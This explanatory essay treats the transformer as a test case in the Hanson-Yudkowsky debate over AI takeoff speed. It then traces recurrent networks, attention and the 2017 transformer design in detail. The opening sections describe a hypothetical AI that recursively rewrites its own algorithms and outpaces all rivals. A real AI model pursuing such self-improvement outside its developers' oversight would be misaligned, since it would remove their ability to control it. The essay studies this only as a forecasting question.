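# The Transformer as a Test of Whether AI Progress Comes in Large Jumps

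## What is a lumpy insight, and why test the idea on the transformer?

The transformer is a design for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values. Google researchers published it in 2017, and nearly every large language model since then has used it. People who study the risks of advanced AI also use it as a test case in an older argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. They disagree about how fast a takeoff would be, and about whether one project would get far ahead of the others or many would advance together.

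Much of that disagreement is about what progress in AI consists of. A lumpy insight is a single idea that delivers a large share of a field's progress in one step, while granular progress consists of many small, mostly independent improvements. Every technical field has some of both, so the dispute is over their proportions, and in particular whether AI owes more to a few big ideas than other fields do.

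The blog essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a future for each of these views. In the gradual one, early systems that help with coding speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the research. In the sudden one, a single key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence, and AI goes from far below human level to human level or beyond without gradual progress.

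### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this at length in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson added another post in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both thought that an economy with machine intelligences would grow far faster than today's, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen.

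Yudkowsky expected it to happen in one place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that scores both men's predictions, quotes him defining "FOOM", the debate's nickname for the event, as a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. Two of his reasons matter here.

One argument for a hard takeoff was recursion. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates it with bonds. A constant investment yields returns that grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, growth follows dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would create a similar feedback loop at every level at once. Yudkowsky thought this loop should either peter out or explode, because only a very precisely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep growth gradual. A reader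 objected that m can take any value, so without an estimate of m the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could calculate the trajectory, and he made only the qualitative forecast. The transformer provides little evidence about this argument, since human researchers invented it by ordinary means.

It bears much more directly on his other reason, insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), Yudkowsky defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His example is calculus, which lets people solve a huge set of problems that would otherwise each need separate work. He contrasted this with an imaginary species that evolves the ability to add 5 to things, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and never arrives at addition. He wrote that programmers with general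 insights into intelligence may gain discontinuous advantages over programmers without them. The review cites pages where he put the number of insights still missing at "about ten" and, at one point, allowed that one or two important ones might be enough. He also guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Together, these claims give the scenario that *Foom & Doom 1* describes as typical of those years, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

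In posts that appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson began with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools could help to improve one another, and his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a few key insights were enough for a small group to get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group had as good a chance as any. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users.

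By 2011, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to one key issue, which he described in *Debating Yudkowsky* as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He gave five reasons to think powerful ones are rare, and three of them bear on the transformer. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small innovations. Older AI researchers report that a new architecture is almost always a rearrangement of old ones. And Hanson claimed that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, so new architecture deserves only a little credit.

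Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution, which he and Hanson interpreted differently. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees but have completely outcompeted them, which suggested to Yudkowsky that a modest change in brain design can create an enormous gap. Hanson attributed the gap to culture, because humans could accumulate what they learned and pass it on through language. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so its effects can arrive suddenly without any great change in the brain. Both interpretations are hard to check, which is one reason to look for a case from AI itself.

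Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hanson thought that insights follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope, and he named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where a big innovation held much of the value. Yudkowsky thought that sudden change could also come from cascades, in which one modest step makes the next possible and the whole series looks like a jump from a distance. A reader of Hanson's blog similarly argued that, for the first atomic bomb, many small improvements each added nothing to the yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Sudden results can therefore come from many small advances, so a jump on a graph does not by itself show that there was a lumpy insight behind it.

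### What hangs on it

If one insight accounts for most of the gain, a team that finds it first may jump well ahead of better-funded rivals, and the lead may widen if the insight also speeds up further research. If the gains are many and small, different groups find different ones, and no group can get far on its own discoveries.

But lumpiness is only one of the factors that Hanson listed in 2008 as affecting how far the best competitor in a market is ahead of the others. "Lumpy design" means that quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones, and it widens the gap. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the leader, and shared standards help them use what leaks. A large idea that everyone can read about and reuse within months would count as lumpy and still give its inventor no lasting lead.

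The answer also affects what kind of safety work is useful. Much early research on AI risk aimed to build a system whose values would not drift over time. Hanson pointed out that such a system protects the world if it is the one dominant AI. If many systems had similar ability, somebody would have to govern all of them, which he thought would be hard.

### Hanson's proposed measure

About ten years after the first debate, Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as new evidence. This program, announced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and it played better without the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that one big research gain should not much change anyone's estimate of how gains in AI are distributed, just as one big earthquake should not much change the estimate for earthquakes.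 He conceded that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

He then proposed measuring lumpiness with citations. Bigger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more of its citations concentrated in a few papers. A review in *Science* had just reported that citation distributions are nearly the same across most disciplines. When each paper's citation count c is divided by the average c₀ for papers of the same discipline and year, the resulting values in most disciplines fall on one curve, close to a lognormal, which has a long tail of highly cited papers. For example, a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 5 has a ratio of 10, as does a paper with 400 in a field that averages 40, and the share of papers with a ratio that high is about equal in the two fields. If machine learning were exceptionally lumpy, its papers should depart from the common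 curve.

Hanson predicted that recent machine learning citations would not be much lumpier than those of most fields through history. He did not do the count himself, but he said that the data to check the prediction should already exist.

Hanson raised a problem with this measure himself in a note he added soon afterwards. Citations might track an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. If so, the best paper of the year would receive about the same multiple of the average whether or not it was a major advance, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence before he would believe it. But the rank hypothesis also predicts the regularity that makes the measure attractive, so a normal-looking curve for machine learning would not show whether citations track size or rank. He suggested patent values as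 a more direct check. Companies may also keep their largest advances secret, and any count of papers would miss those, although Google did publish the transformer.

Another approach is to measure the jump itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, expresses a discontinuity as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising two points a year and then jumps twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that were robustly equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some metric, and 53 that were smaller or less robust. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group found no argument convincing enough to put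 the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate for technology in general, but it considers the question open.

### Why the transformer

Both sides cite the transformer because each can see its own theory in it. It came nine years after the first debate, so neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could have shaped his position to fit it. It also has a date, a paper and published scores, which a vaguer idea such as "deep learning" lacks. Someone inclined to Yudkowsky's view sees one fairly simple design that displaced a variety of others and went on to work for language, images and much else. Someone inclined to Hanson's view sees a field settling on a standard, as he had said new technologies usually do, after which an improvement found in one laboratory could help all the others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this convergence clearly in Hanson's favour. The case was still disputed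 in 2021, when Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, the researcher to whom the "gradualist torch" had passed, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts it. But people picked the transformer because it was big, and by Hanson's earthquake argument a single big event is weak evidence about the whole distribution. The case can therefore show whether the best recent candidate for a lumpy insight really was one, but not how often such insights occur.

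### Measuring a better method

Measuring the size of an idea requires a unit. A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and large models have billions of them. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly making predictions on example data, calculating how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

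Loss is the error that training is designed to reduce. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, which may be a piece of a word). If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text.

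More compute, well spent, lowers the loss, and so does a better method. That makes it possible to express one in terms of the other. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute that the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that the new method needs to reach the same loss:

gain = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the new method has a gain of 10.

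The unit makes it possible to compare an idea's contribution with that of money and hardware. According to the review of the debate, the compute used in machine learning runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, so a gain of 10 equals about 20 months of growth in compute at that pace. That would be a big contribution from a single idea, though well short of the leap that Yudkowsky had in mind. A single number can mislead, however, because the gain may depend on the loss at which it is measured. And if the old method could not reach the new one's loss with any amount of compute, the ratio has no finite value.

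### Six tests

Hanson and Yudkowsky left their dispute too loosely defined for one case to settle. Neither of them drew up the six questions below, but each question addresses a claim that one side needs to be true. The answers can differ from one question to the next. For example, an idea may be original and large and still spread so fast that nobody profits from having had it first.

1. How much of the design was new in 2017? Hanson's claim that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones predicts that the answer is "not much".
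2. How large was the gain when the transformer first appeared, measured against the best rival systems of the time?
3. Did the gain grow with scale? An idea worth a factor of 2 in a small experiment and 50 in a very large one would look like a refinement at first and like a lump some years later.
4. Did the inventor keep the advantage? The scenario of a runaway leader needs Google to have stayed ahead because of the transformer, or at least to have had the chance.
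5. What share of later progress does it explain, against growth in compute, growth in data, and the small refinements that changed the transformer or its training but kept the basic design?
6. Could something else have replaced it? If another architecture would have done nearly as well, or would have arrived a year or two later, the world owes less to this one insight than the number of models built on it suggests.

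## How does a transformer work, and what did the 2017 design change?

Several of these tests depend on details of the transformer's design, which are easiest to understand by comparison with the networks it replaced. In the mid-2010s, researchers mostly used recurrent neural networks to translate or generate text.

### Recurrent networks and their limits

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its memory (the hidden state) is another vector. At step t the network combines the new token's vector x_t with the previous state:

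h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Training sets the parameters of f. The main type of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step.

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence and writes another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built one from two LSTMs to translate English into French. The first LSTM, the encoder, read the English sentence and ended with a state of 8,000 numbers, however long the sentence was. The second, the decoder, started from those numbers and wrote the French one word at a time.

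A recurrent network has to process words in order because its state after word 50 depends on its state after word 49. A 50-word sentence therefore takes 50 steps, however many processors are available. Sutskever and colleagues processed 1,700 words per second on one GPU, a chip that does many operations at once. With eight GPUs they reached 6,300 words per second, only 3.7 times the speed, and training still took about ten days. They gave each of the network's four layers its own GPU and used the other four to choose among the 80,000 words of the output vocabulary, but the network still had to process the words in order.

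Recurrent networks also lose information from far back. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by another factor. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that if every factor is at most some number η below 1, no more than η^k of the signal is left after k steps. With η = 0.9, that limit is 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50, so the network learns very little about how a word depends on another word 50 places earlier.

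The LSTM's gates reduce this problem but don't remove it. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained an ordinary LSTM language model and then altered its input text at test time. Text more than about 200 tokens back made almost no difference to the loss. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not increase the loss, but replacing them with random words did. At that distance, the network retained rough information about the topic but not the order of the words. Changing the model's size did not change the pattern, but the training texts were small (0.9 and 2.1 million tokens), and more data might have helped.

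The fixed-size state caused further problems in translation. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, tested a recurrent model on English and French with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, where higher is better. The model scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.9 on sentences of all lengths, while an older system that translated phrase by phrase did about equally well on both. They suspected that the fixed-size vector was too small to hold a long sentence. Part of the drop may have come from their training data, which contained no sentence over 30 words. Sutskever and colleagues had little trouble with long sentences after they reversed the word order of the English input, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 by bringing the first words of the two sentences close together.

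Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, found a more general remedy. Their model kept the encoder's state for every word of the source sentence. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder gave each state a weight and took the weighted average. This mechanism, called attention, lets a model combine information from many positions at once. Their best model showed no loss of quality even on sentences of 50 words or more. But its encoder and decoder were still recurrent networks, which had to process words in order.

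### Attention without recurrence

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent network around it. The transformer relies on self-attention, in which each position in a sequence draws on information from the other positions.

A transformer starts with a learned table that gives each token in the vocabulary a vector, of 512 numbers in the standard version. Self-attention then multiplies each token's vector x by three learned matrices to produce a query q = xW^Q, a key k = xW^K and a value v = xW^V. One token's query and another token's key determine how much the first token draws on the second, and the second token's value is the information it draws.

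For each token, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the dot product of the token's query with every token's key. To get a dot product, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A large dot product means a good match.
2. Divide each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vectors.
3. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
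4. Multiply every token's value by its weight and add them up. The sum is the token's new vector.

Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V puts the whole calculation on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, illustrates its use with the word "bank", which can mean a business or the side of a river. Take the three-word sentence "Rivers erode banks", and let every vector have two numbers. Suppose that the first number of a value measures association with money and the second association with landscape. (The numbers in real networks rarely have such neat meanings.) The value of "banks" is (1, 1), because the word alone could mean either. Let its query be (1, 2), and let the keys and values be as follows. The calculation for "banks" is then:

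| Word | Key | Dot product with (1, 2) | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (0, 2) |
| erode | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | (0, 1) |
| banks | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (1, 1) |

The fifth column adds up to 22.03, and dividing each of its entries by that total gives the weights. The new vector's first number is 0.187 × 1 = 0.19, since the other two values have 0 in that place. Its second number is 0.768 × 2 + 0.045 × 1 + 0.187 × 1 = 1.77. Attention has turned the evenly balanced (1, 1) into (0.19, 1.77), which is clearly about landscape. "Rivers" and "erode" get new vectors in the same way from their own queries, and all three calculations can run at the same time.

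The division by √d_k matters more when vectors are longer. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The standard transformer uses d_k = 64, so a dot product is typically about 8 away from zero. Without the division, two scores that differ by 8 would get weights in a ratio of e⁸, nearly 3,000 to 1. Small changes to the parameters would then hardly affect the softmax output, leaving almost no gradient for training. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

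### The rest of the design

A single weighted average blurs together everything it takes in, so the transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The standard version has 8 heads, each with vectors of 64 numbers. It joins their outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies that by another learned matrix. Because the vectors are shorter, 8 heads take about as much computation as a single head with vectors of 512. Different heads can pick up different relations. In the trained model, some heads linked a pronoun to the noun it stood for.

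Attention takes no account of word order. In the example above, "Banks erode rivers" would give "banks" exactly the same new vector, because the same three words contribute to the same sum. To fix this, the transformer adds a position signal to each token's vector at the start:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))
PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the token's place in the sequence and i numbers the pairs of entries in the vector. The first pair repeats about every 6 positions, and the period grows with each later pair, up to almost 63,000 positions. Together the pairs give each position a distinct pattern. Vaswani and colleagues chose these waves partly because they hoped the model would handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. When they let the model learn its position signals instead, the results were nearly identical.

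After attention, each token's vector goes separately through a small feed-forward network. This expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the vector back to 512:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. Although the 2017 paper is titled "Attention Is All You Need", this network has about 2.1 million parameters per layer, twice as many as a self-attention block.

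Two further devices make it possible to train a deep stack of such layers. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. In the example, if the vector for "banks" was (1, 1) before attention, it would be (1.19, 2.77) afterwards. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector to a standard average and spread, which keeps the numbers from drifting as they pass through many layers.

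Like its recurrent predecessors, the 2017 model had an encoder and a decoder. It used six layers for each. An encoder layer consists of self-attention followed by a feed-forward network. A decoder layer has an extra attention block between the two. The queries in this block come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, so each position in the translation can draw on the whole source sentence. The decoder's self-attention masks all later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so the model cannot use words it has yet to predict. A final layer turns each of the decoder's output vectors into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

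Vaswani and colleagues also changed the model one part at a time and measured the effect on an English-to-German development set, where the standard model scored 25.8 BLEU. The score fell to 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight, to 23.7 with two layers instead of six, and to 24.6 without dropout, an older training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout therefore mattered about as much as having several heads. None of these tests removed self-attention itself, so these results only compare the supporting parts.

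### What a layer costs

The 2017 paper compares four kinds of layer by how the computation they require grows with the sequence length n and the vector length d. O(n) means roughly proportional to n when n is large. Convolutional layers, the main alternative to recurrence at the time, combine each position with a window of k neighbours. Restricted self-attention limits each position to a neighbourhood of size r.

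| Layer type | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |
| Restricted self-attention | O(r·n·d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

The last column is relevant to fading. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 49 steps to reach the last word. Self-attention connects them in one step.

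Self-attention needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the text length n is smaller than the vector size d. For a 50-word sentence and d = 512, self-attention needs about 50² × 512 = 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 50 × 512² = 13 million. The two are equal at n = 512. For a text of 5,000 tokens, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence, because its count grows with the square of the length. The sentences that models processed in 2017 were short enough that this didn't matter much.

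The table understates the transformer's arithmetic, though, because it leaves out the feed-forward network that follows each attention block. That network alone needs 2 × 512 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, multiplications per token. An LSTM layer with vectors of 512 numbers needs the same amount, because it multiplies the new input and the old state by four 512 × 512 matrices each. A complete transformer layer therefore does at least as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer of the same width, but during training it can process all the tokens in a sequence at once instead of waiting for each one to finish before starting the next.

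### Why parallel chips favour it

The machines that train neural networks are fast because they do many operations at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues trained on eight P100 GPUs, each of which has 3,584 cores and can do 10.6 trillion operations per second, according to the manufacturer, NVIDIA. Google's chip, the TPU, has a grid of 256 × 256 units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). The grid can do 65,536 multiplications at once if that many are ready to do.

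An idealised calculation for a 1,000-token text shows the effect. It assumes that each chip does 65,536 multiplications per tick and that chips exchange data instantly. With d = 512, an LSTM layer needs 2.1 billion multiplications and a transformer layer needs about 4.2 billion, since attention at this length takes roughly as many as the feed-forward network. On a single chip the LSTM layer is faster, taking 32,000 ticks against 64,000. With a thousand chips, the transformer layer takes about 64 ticks, but the LSTM layer still takes at least 1,000 because each token must wait for the previous one to finish, which leaves nearly all of the additional chips idle.

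One way round this is to give each of the thousand chips a different text. Researchers already trained recurrent networks on batches of sentences, and Sutskever and colleagues used batches of 128. But Vaswani and colleagues noted that memory limits how many examples fit in a batch, and that the limit gets tighter as sequences get longer. So the transformer's advantage is small for short sentences on one chip and grows with the length of the text and the number of chips.

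Some of the handicap of recurrent networks was also avoidable. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, made them about ten times faster than a naive implementation by running more of the network's operations at the same time. A few months after the transformer paper, Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, attributed the difficulty of parallelizing ordinary recurrent networks to the non-linear way each state depends on the previous one. If the dependence is linear, a chip can combine many steps in parallel, and their method sped up several such networks by up to nine times. Their result suggests that parallel training did not strictly require giving up recurrence, although it did require a different recurrence from the LSTM's.

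Parallelism helps most in training. The correct translation is already available then, so the masked decoder can predict all of its tokens at once, each from the ones before it. When the model translates a new sentence, it still has to write one token at a time, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the same restriction for any language model that generates text this way. Most of the waiting had been in training, though, and the standard transformer finished training in 12 hours on its eight GPUs.

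### What went, what stayed and what came later

The 2017 design removed recurrence and used no convolution. It kept the encoder and decoder, the attention between them, and several other parts of earlier networks. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first sequence-to-sequence model to rely entirely on self-attention. Removing recurrence had two drawbacks. When generating text, a transformer has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token, whereas a recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size however long the text is. A transformer also needs position signals to supply the order that recurrence provided.

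Most of today's language models have also dropped the encoder. A chatbot's prompt and its answer form one continuous text, so there is no separate source sentence to encode. Each layer of these decoder-only models has masked self-attention and a feed-forward network, but no attention between encoder and decoder. The first model in OpenAI's GPT series already had this form. Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1* quotes the model's developers as describing 12 decoder layers with 12 attention heads and vectors of 768 numbers.

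Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compares GPT-2, from 2019, with open models up to 2026 and finds that the later models are much larger but look surprisingly similar. Most now apply the position signal by rotating the queries and keys, and many let several heads share keys and values to save memory. Normalisation usually comes before each block instead of after it. Some models also replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

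The 2017 design removed recurrence, but some later designs have brought it back. The 93 designs that Raschka had catalogued by the time of *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* include hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers or with the related state-space layers, which also carry a fixed-size state forward.

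## How much of the transformer already existed before 2017?

Nearly every part of the transformer had appeared in print by March 2017, three months before Vaswani and colleagues published the full design. This case fits well with Hanson's claim that a new architecture is almost always a rearrangement of old ones. But as far as the team knew, nobody had yet built a sequence-to-sequence model on self-attention alone, and other groups trying to avoid recurrence had mostly used convolution.

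### Encoders, decoders and attention

The encoder-decoder layout goes back at least to 2013, when Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom built what Sutskever and colleagues describe as the first network to turn a whole input sentence into a vector. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, June 2014) used a pair of recurrent networks to score pairs of phrases. Adding these scores to an existing translation system improved its translations.

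By September, Sutskever and colleagues had models that handled the entire translation with a pair of LSTMs. Five of these models combined scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best entry in that year's translation contest.

In the same month, Bahdanau and colleagues measured the effect of attention by training two recurrent models on the same English-French data with the same procedure, one with attention and one without. The model without attention scored 17.8, and the model with it scored 26.8. That is a big gain for one idea, but attention also had a forerunner. Sutskever and colleagues credited Alex Graves with an earlier mechanism of this kind and called the translation version "an elegant variant" of it.

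Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, worked on English to German a year later and reported the gain from each change they made:

| Change | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM encoder and decoder | 11.3 | |
| Reverse the source sentence | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Add dropout | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Add attention over the source sentence | 16.8 | 2.8 |
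| Feed each attention result into the next step | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Narrow attention to a window of the source | 19.0 | 0.9 |
| Use attention to fill in unknown words | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Combine eight models | 23.0 | 2.1 |

Attention was the biggest single step, but it accounts for only 2.8 of the 11.7 points, about a quarter. The next three steps only make sense in a model that already has attention, and counting them towards attention raises its total to 6.9 points, or 59%. The table can therefore support either side of the takeoff debate, depending on whether an idea gets credit for the refinements it makes possible, a question that also applies to the transformer.

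### Queries, keys and values

Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network to score how well each source word matched the next word of the translation. The transformer scores matches with dot products instead, and uses separate vectors for matching and for content. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) already used both.

Their network answered questions about very short stories. In one story, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is. The network stores two vectors for each sentence i, which are m_i for matching and c_i for content, and it turns the question into a vector u. It then calculates

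p_i = softmax(u · m_i), o = Σ p_i c_i

In the transformer's terms, u is the query, the m_i are the keys and the c_i are the values. The formula lacks only the division by √d_k. The network then adds the result to the question, u + o, and runs the calculation again, so it already had what amounts to a residual connection. Repeating the calculation reduced the error rate on questions that required two facts from the story, from 62.0% with one round of attention to 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three.

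Sukhbaatar and colleagues also had to account for word order. In the first version of their network, a sentence's vector was just the sum of its words' vectors. On one task where word order mattered, this version got 32.0% of the answers wrong, while a version that weighted each word by its position got 3.8% wrong. They also added a learned vector to each sentence's memory to mark the sentence's place in the story, much as the transformer adds a position signal to each token.

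The memory network lacked self-attention, because the question attended to the stored sentences but the sentences did not attend to each other. It performed about as well as recurrent networks on ordinary language modelling.

Luong and colleagues then tried several scoring methods in translation. With attention over the whole source sentence, dot products gave 18.6 BLEU and a version with an extra learned matrix gave 17.3. A small scoring network did badly, which they suspected was because they had simplified it. Vaswani and colleagues described this dot-product attention as identical to theirs except for the scaling factor. They also cited a comparison from early 2017 in which unscaled dot products did worse than scoring networks when the vectors were long, so the problem that dividing by √d_k addresses was known before the transformer appeared.

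### Attention within one text

*Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, January 2016) let the words of a single sentence attend to one another. Its LSTM kept a separate memory slot for every earlier word and took a weighted mix of the slots at each step. The network was tested on about a million words of text and scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. With one layer, perplexity fell from 115 to 108, lowering the loss from 4.74 to 4.68. With three layers, the network reached 102, compared with 107 for the best of the other LSTM designs. But the attention weights at each word depended on the result from the word before, so the network still had to process the words in order.

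Five months later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) removed the recurrent network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. One of the four researchers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later started the transformer project. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It matched each word with the most relevant words of the other sentence, compared the matched parts separately, and added up the results, all of which could run in parallel. It classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly with 382,000 parameters, while Cheng and colleagues' network needed 3.4 million for the same score. Adding attention within each sentence raised the score to 86.8%, or about 49 more correct answers out of 9,824.

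This was good evidence that attention could work without recurrence, but only on a task with three possible answers. It also showed that ignoring word order can cause errors. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, the model labeled "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as necessarily true. Two earlier models that used word order labeled it correctly. The version with attention inside each sentence made the same mistake, even though it included a term for the distance between words.

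The next idea was to run several attention calculations side by side. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, March 2017) used an LSTM to read a sentence and then took several weighted averages of its states, so that each average could pick up a different aspect of the meaning. A penalty during training discouraged the averages from focusing on the same words. The model correctly predicted the star ratings of 64.2% of restaurant and shop reviews, against 62.0% for an LSTM without attention. These averages resemble the transformer's heads, but the model computed them only once per sentence, and on top of a recurrent network. Lin and colleagues noted that another group had independently proposed the same attention mechanism, with a single average, for answering questions.

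### Parts from elsewhere in machine learning

The transformer also depends on several techniques unrelated to attention. Vaswani and colleagues credited residual connections to an image-recognition network that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2016, and layer normalisation to a July 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton. Dropout dates from 2014.

In 2015, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, a training method that sets a separate step size for each parameter. The 2017 team combined it with a schedule that raised the learning rate steadily for the first 4,000 steps, to about 0.0007 in the standard model, and then lowered it in proportion to one over the square root of the step number.

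Subword tokens, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues brought to translation in 2015, let a model build rare words from pieces. The translation models of 2014 could write only the words on a fixed list. Bahdanau and colleagues used a list of 30,000 words per language, and their model scored 26.8 BLEU on the full test set but 34.2 on the sentences in which every word was on the list. (Sentences full of common words may also be easier, so the list may not explain the whole gap.) The transformer used about 37,000 subword tokens for English and German together.

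The dates help show how large a jump the invention was. In late 2014, someone who thought of translating with attention alone would have had no published versions of layer normalisation, residual connections or subword translation to use. The idea might still have worked, but it would have looked less impressive.

### Other attempts to drop recurrence

In October 2016, eight months before the transformer, *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues) listed what a good translation network should have. It should run in parallel along the sentence, and its running time should grow only in proportion to the text's length. Its encoding of a sentence should grow with the sentence's length, and a short path through the network should connect any two words. Vaswani and colleagues later justified self-attention with a very similar list: computation per layer,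 parallelism and path length.

Kalchbrenner's group, at Google's DeepMind, reached a different design from these requirements. Their network, ByteNet, used convolutions over spaced-out positions instead of recurrence or attention. The spacing doubled from layer to layer. With a window of 3 positions, five ordinary convolutional layers cover 11 positions, but five layers whose spacing grows from 1 to 16 cover 63. The group rejected attention because the computation it needs grows with the product of the two sentence lengths. This was a serious objection because ByteNet worked on single characters, which made its sequences several times longer than the same sentences in words.

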